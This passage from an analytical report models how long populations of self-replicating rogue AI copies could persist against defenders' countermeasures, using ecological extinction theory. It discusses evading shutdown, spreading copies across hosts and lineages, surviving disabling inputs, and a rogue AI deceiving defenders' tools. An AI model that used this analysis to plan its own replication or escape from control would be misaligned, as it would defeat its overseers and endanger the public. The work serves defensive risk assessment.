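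### Emergency responses that RAND has assessed

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three extreme responses to a dangerous AI system that had spread around the world. These were a worldwide internet shutdown, the use of specialised AI tools against the rogue system, and an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which can damage electronics over a wide area. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he concluded that none of them is reliable and that all could cause catastrophic damage to everyone else.

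An electromagnetic pulse is a host-level countermeasure on a very large scale. It would damage machines based on their location, whatever model they run. Copies in the affected region might be lost together while identical copies on another continent kept running. Attacking every copy this way would mean attacking electronics worldwide.

An internet shutdown fits neither category well because it doesn't remove any copies directly. It would cut off agents that need a provider's model, but copies with their own weights could keep running and wait for the connection to return. They could not spread or warn each other in the meantime, but defenders could not send them a disabling input over the internet either. A shutdown could therefore hinder the countermeasure most likely to exploit the copies being identical.

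Specialised AI tools could work at the host level, by quickly finding infected machines and cleaning them one at a time, or at the model level, by finding a weakness in the rogue model and delivering an input that exploits it. Of the three options, only specialised AI tools could take advantage of the copies' shared weights.

Vermeer describes his study as preliminary, and it covers only measures that someone could in principle take quickly and alone. His doubts apply to those measures, not to ordinary ones such as revoking credentials, closing accounts or stopping a model on its provider's servers, which were enough to contain OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Ordinary measures would be less effective against open-weight copies on unmonitored machines. Defenders might then have to rely on their own AI tools, and if they ran thousands of copies of one tool, a rogue AI that learned to deceive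 one copy of the tool could probably deceive the rest.

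## How copy numbers should enter estimates of persistence

The founder formula estimates whether a population takes hold. An established population can still die out later, and how long it lasts depends more on how many individuals its environment can support than on how many founders it had. Ten copies of an AI model and a thousand copies might eventually fill the same number of unguarded machines, if they multiply faster than defenders remove them. After that, how long they last depends on how many such machines there are and how often copies fail together.

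### Individual luck, bad periods and catastrophes

In *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, Lande (1993) worked out how the average time to extinction depends on a population's maximum size. In his model, a population grows at an average rate *r* until it reaches a ceiling, *K*, and counts as extinct once it falls to one individual. He starts each population at the ceiling because a growing population soon reaches it from almost any starting size.

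If individuals die and reproduce independently, the average time to extinction, *T*, grows almost exponentially with the ceiling:

T ∝ e^(2rK/D)/K

The sign ∝ means "is roughly proportional to", and *D* measures how much the number of successors individuals leave varies by chance. Such a population dies out only if nearly all its members are unlucky at about the same time. Each extra individual reduces the chance of extinction by about the same factor, as each extra founder does in the founder formula.

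Good and bad periods that affect every individual have a different effect. If *C* is the variance they cause in the growth rate, the time to extinction grows only as a power of the ceiling:

T ∝ K^(2r/C − 1)

A month that halves a population of ten will also halve a population of ten thousand. A large population lasts longer only because it takes more such months to wipe it out, and ten thousand copies can survive just twice as many halvings as a hundred.

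The table uses Lande's full formulas with *r* set to 0.1 per month, *D* to 1 and *C* to 0.1. Each column includes only one kind of luck.

| Ceiling (K) | Individual luck only | Shared good and bad months only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 24 months | 134 months |
| 100 | 210 million months | 1,900 months |
| 1,000 | About 3 × 10^85 months | 20,000 months |

Individual luck is the greater danger when the ceiling is ten, because it doesn't average out among so few copies. At a ceiling of a hundred it hardly matters, and any realistic estimate has to be based on the shared months.

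Lande also considered catastrophes that each remove a fixed share of the population. Here too the time to extinction grows as a power of the ceiling:

T ∝ K^(x/ε), where x solves x/(e^x − 1) = λε/r

In this formula, λ is the average number of catastrophes per month, and ε is the natural logarithm of the factor by which each catastrophe divides the population. Suppose a catastrophe removes 90% of the copies once every 50 months on average, and the population grows at a rate of 0.1 a month in between. Raising the ceiling tenfold then makes the population last about four times as long.

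All these results require growth to be positive in the long run, and a positive average doesn't guarantee that. A population that grows by 60% in half of all months and shrinks by 50% in the rest grows by 5% a month on average. But a good month and a bad month multiply it by 0.8, so it will almost certainly die out. *Stochastic population models* (Engen 2011) gives an example in which extinction is certain but the expected size rises by 1% a year forever, because a tiny chance of an enormous population keeps the average up.

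If long-run growth is negative, the time to extinction grows only with the logarithm of the ceiling. In the catastrophe example, long-run growth turns negative if catastrophes come every 20 months instead of every 50. Raising the ceiling tenfold then adds about 150 months to the time to extinction, however high the ceiling already was.

When growth is fast and catastrophes are rare, the time to extinction can rise faster than the population ceiling does. At a growth rate of 0.1 a month, this happens even with catastrophes that kill 86% of the population, provided they come less often than about once every 64 months. Earlier researchers had concluded that size gives little protection against shared bad luck, but Lande showed that some of them had assumed negative long-run growth. He remarked of one such assumption that few species would exist if it were generally true.

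Large numbers can therefore protect a population against shared causes, but only if each catastrophe leaves survivors. If a single catastrophe kills everyone, Lande's equations reduce to T = 1/λ, the average wait for the first catastrophe, however high the population ceiling is. Wilcox and Elderd (2003) point out that the usual advice to conservationists to aim for larger populations is based on models that treat catastrophes simply.

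### Measuring shared luck

Shared luck may sound too vague to measure, but Engen gives it an exact definition, which he had proposed with Bakke and Islam in 1998. An individual's contribution to the next period is the number of its surviving offspring, plus one if it survives itself. The environmental variance, *C* in the formulas above, is the covariance between the contributions of two individuals in the same period. In a population of *N*, the variance of the change in size is

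D × N + C × N²

A single contribution has variance C + D, so the correlation between two contributions is ρ = C/(C + D). Written in terms of ρ, the expression contains 1 + (N − 1)ρ, the factor by which Kish's formula reduces the effective number of founders. This ρ describes what happens to two copies in one month. The correlation between the survival of their lineages covers everything that happens to their descendants, so its value can differ from ρ.

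Dividing the expression by N² gives the variance of the population's growth rate, D/N + C. Adding copies shrinks D/N but leaves C unchanged. The two terms are equal at about 1/ρ copies, so with several thousand copies, even a monthly correlation of 0.001 adds more variance than individual luck does. The values in the table above correspond to a correlation of about 0.09.

Engen illustrates the difference with two bird populations. Song sparrows on Mandarte Island left few successors in 1988 and many in 1990, which suggests a large shared component. Great tits in Wytham Wood, near Oxford, varied less from year to year, although individual birds still did better or worse than their neighbours.

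One year's records of many birds are enough to estimate *D* well, because *D* concerns differences within a year, but they provide only one observation of the shared conditions. Engen notes that biologists consider twenty years of data a long series, yet it contains only twenty observations of the environment, so estimates of *C* are always rather uncertain. Similarly, watching ten thousand AI copies for a month would show accurately how much their luck differs but reveal almost nothing about how often they all have a bad month.

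No such records exist for AI copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, found that AI systems had demonstrated persistence only in certain laboratory settings. The replication experiments since then did not measure persistence. Even a long record could give a *C* close to zero if defenders had not yet used a countermeasure that works on every copy.

### Copying faster than removal

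Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler test in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They describe AI systems that could earn money, rent machines and install new copies of themselves without human help. They argue that such a lineage persists if it brings new copies online faster than others take them down. They call this a "race condition".

The test is useful but limited. If copies are removed faster than they are made, starting with many more of them adds relatively little time. A population that shrinks by 10% a month falls to one copy in about 44 months if it starts with 100, and in about 87 months if it starts with 10,000.

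If copying is faster and removals are independent, the two rates also determine *p*, the chance that one copy leaves a surviving lineage. Suppose copying is twice as fast as removal. One time in three, defenders remove a copy before it has copied itself. Two times in three, it copies itself first, and then both resulting lineages have to die out. If *x* is the chance that one copy's lineage dies out,

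x = 1/3 + 2/3 × x²

which gives x = 1/2. In general, *x* is the removal rate divided by the copying rate, and *p* is 1 − x. A single copy with a twofold advantage has a 50% chance of founding a lasting lineage, and ten such copies have a 99.9% chance that at least one will. A *p* of 1%, as in many earlier examples, would mean that copying is only about 1% faster than removal.

The test compares average rates, though, and an average doesn't show whether copies disappear one at a time or all at once. Suppose that each month defenders have a 10% chance of removing any given copy, independently of the others, and a 1% chance of using a model-level countermeasure that removes every copy. Any survivors replace all losses by the end of the month.

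| Copies maintained | Average persistence without the model-level countermeasure | Average persistence with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 100 months | 50 months |
| 3 | 1,000 months | 91 months |
| 10 | 10 billion months | 100 months |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 months | 100 months |

Going from one copy to three makes the population last ten times as long, but going from ten to ten thousand makes almost no difference. Extra copies help only until losing them all to separate causes is much less likely than losing them all to a shared one.

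In this example, the model-level countermeasure raises each copy's average risk from 10% to 10.9% a month. If all of the 10.9% were independent, ten copies would last about 4 billion months on average instead of 100. The copying and removal rates are the same in both cases, so the test Qu and colleagues propose can't distinguish them.

Qu and colleagues discuss one shared cause of failure, a common wallet that the copies' developer could empty. They expect shared wallets, or systems in which copies pay part of their earnings to the developer, to appear first because the developer profits from them. Early populations of this kind might therefore be easier to stop than we would expect from their numbers.

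The example also assumes that the chance of a model-level countermeasure doesn't depend on how many copies there are. People would probably search harder for one if the population were large. If the monthly chance were 1% with a hundred copies and 5% with ten thousand, the smaller population would last 100 months on average and the larger one 20 months.

### Copies beyond the countermeasure's reach

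The number of copies matters again if the countermeasure misses some of them. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, no party could enforce a shutdown across a whole population of self-replicating agents once they were loose. Some copies might be on machines that are switched off, or might not accept messages.

Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of being out of reach when defenders use the countermeasure, independently of the others. The last column of the table assumes that any survivors rebuild the population before defenders use the countermeasure again.

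| Copies | Chance that at least one escapes | Average persistence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 101 months |
| 100 | 9.5% | 111 months |
| 1,000 | 63% | 272 months |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 2.2 million months |

A countermeasure that works against each copy 99.9% of the time will probably stop all of a hundred copies, but will almost certainly miss at least one of ten thousand. This is a strong argument for counting copies, but it depends on several assumptions.

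About ten of ten thousand copies survive the first use of the countermeasure. Defenders would be unlikely to wait for the population to recover, and could repeat the countermeasure the next day. If the ten survived by chance, and not because of a filter that would block the input again, the chance that any copy survives both uses is about 1%.

Whether a copy is out of reach may also depend on something that copies share, such as a software setting, and even a weak correlation has a large effect. With a correlation of 0.01 between copies' chances of escaping, the beta model gives a 37% chance that at least one of ten thousand copies escapes.

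Finally, one survivor may not be enough for a population to recover. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that collaboration between agents creates a population threshold for takeoff. Biologists call a similar pattern an *Allee effect*. In some species, individuals do worse when few others are around, for instance because they can't find mates, and a population below a certain size dies out. If copies of an AI model could recover only in groups of at least 20, perhaps because some earn money while others look for machines, the chance that enough of ten thousand would escape is about 0.3%, compared with a 99.995% chance that at least one would.

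Engen shows that luck alone can have a similar effect. A population of *N* has a long-run growth rate of roughly

r − C/2 − D/(2N)

The last term is large when *N* is small. With *r* and *C* both at 0.04 and *D* at 1, he finds that populations of fewer than about 20 tend to shrink, even though their members are no worse off than those of a large population. The few copies that survived a countermeasure would also tend to dwindle, unless they could copy themselves much faster than defenders found them.

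### When copies arrive one after another

A population can also return after it has died out, because anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can start new copies. An estimate that covers several years should therefore allow for later arrivals. These may not be independent chances for the population to persist, even if they come months apart.

Haccou and Serra modelled crop genes entering a wild plant population at two locations. They explain that plants arriving a year apart tend to succeed or fail together because their descendants live through almost the same series of good and bad years. This is true even if each year's weather is independent of the weather the year before.

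Let *q₁*, *q₂* and so on be the chances that each arrival fails, given the conditions that its descendants will meet. The chance that at least one of *n* arrivals succeeds is

1 − average of (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where the average covers all possible futures. When arrivals tend to fail together, this chance is lower than it would be for independent arrivals, just as it is for founders that share an unknown *p*.

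Releasing an AI copy later avoids only events that are already over. A copy released in June escapes a power failure in March, but a disabling input that defenders discover in December threatens every lineage released that year. For plants, spreading arrivals over places with different conditions makes their fates less correlated. The AI equivalent would be releasing different models, or running copies in places where different people are responsible for removing them.

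Haccou and Serra also found that average growth can be a poor guide to establishment. Long good and bad spells reduced the chance of establishment when the two locations were nearly alike, but they never reduced the long-run growth rate. Comparing copying and removal rates could mislead in the same way, because it leaves out the link between one arrival's failure and the next arrival's failure.

In the same nearly uniform setting, the average chance of establishment per generation was between 3 and 370 times the median. Most sequences of conditions gave newcomers very little chance, while a few gave them a very good one. If the prospects of AI copies are similarly uneven, an average over all scenarios will mostly reflect a few unlikely ones, and an analyst should report those unlikely scenarios separately.

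### A procedure for estimates

These results suggest four steps for an analyst who wants to turn a number of copies into an estimate:

1. List the events that could remove many copies at once, and group the copies by which events would reach them. One copy can belong to several groups.
2. Choose a period, such as a year, and estimate the chance that each event removes its whole group in that time.
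3. For each combination of events, count the copies that remain and apply the founder formula only to those.
4. Average the results, weighted by how likely each combination is, and repeat the calculation for several correlations between groups.

Suppose there are 3,000 copies, and any one lineage has a 20% chance of surviving the model-level countermeasures that defenders will try this year. If all the copies belong to one lineage, the population has a 20% chance of surviving. If they belong to three lineages of 1,000 that survive or fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The increase comes entirely from the number of lineages.

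However, the lineages may not be independent. They may share a weakness, whether they are fine-tuned versions of one original or models from different companies. Defenders who find an input that disables one lineage will try variations of it on the others. All three might also depend on one harness or lose their machines to the same security update.

The table shows how the result changes with the correlation between lineages, using the beta model.

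| Correlation between lineages (ρ) | Chance that at least one of three survives |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.3 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 27% |
| 1 | 20% |

With so few units, the choice of model hardly matters. At a correlation of 0.5, the all-or-nothing model gives 31% and the beta model gives 33%. The gap becomes very large with thousands of units, so counting lineages instead of copies avoids much of it.

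Nobody has measured the correlation between lineages' survival. In the tests described earlier, different models' wrong answers had correlations of 0.40 to 0.77. Those figures can't be used as estimates of the correlation in survival, but they are a good reason to report results for other values of ρ as well as for ρ = 0.

Real populations would face other shared causes. Suppose each lineage's copies are split equally between two hosting companies, and each company independently has a 30% chance of removing everything on its machines. Each copy that avoids all these events has a 1% chance of leaving a surviving line of descendants.

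There is a 9% chance that both companies remove their copies, leaving none, a 42% chance that exactly one does, leaving half of each lineage, and a 49% chance that neither does. The analyst calculates the chance of survival in each case, treating the three lineages as independent, and averages the results, weighted by their probabilities. The shortcut is to multiply all the risks into one chance per copy (0.7 × 0.2 × 1%, or 0.14%) and put that into the founder formula.

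| Copies in each of three lineages | Shortcut | Four-step procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 34% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 98.5% | 44% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 44% |

The shortcut is accurate for thirty copies in all, when each copy counts almost fully. At three thousand copies, the shortcut more than doubles the estimate, and further copies add almost nothing to the chance of persistence. A fourth independent lineage would raise that chance to about 54%, so someone assessing this population would learn more from counting its lineages than from counting its copies exactly.

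An average persistence of 100 months can also give a false sense of precision, because many populations die out long before the average. Engen shows that the time to extinction of a population near its ceiling roughly follows an exponential distribution. With a 1% risk each month, a population has an 11% chance of dying out in the first year and about a 50% chance within 69 months. Conservation biologists often ask instead how likely a population is to survive a fixed time. By one standard that Engen describes, a population is viable if it has at most a 10% chance of dying out within 100 years, which requires an average persistence of about 950 years.

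Average persistence is also very sensitive to uncertainty about the risk. With a 1% monthly chance of total loss, it is 100 months. If that chance is instead equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, its mean is still 1%, but average persistence rises to 526 months because the low-risk case lasts so long. The chance of surviving the first year is 89% either way. The chance of surviving one year, or five, is therefore safer to report than an average lifetime, and defenders can check it sooner.
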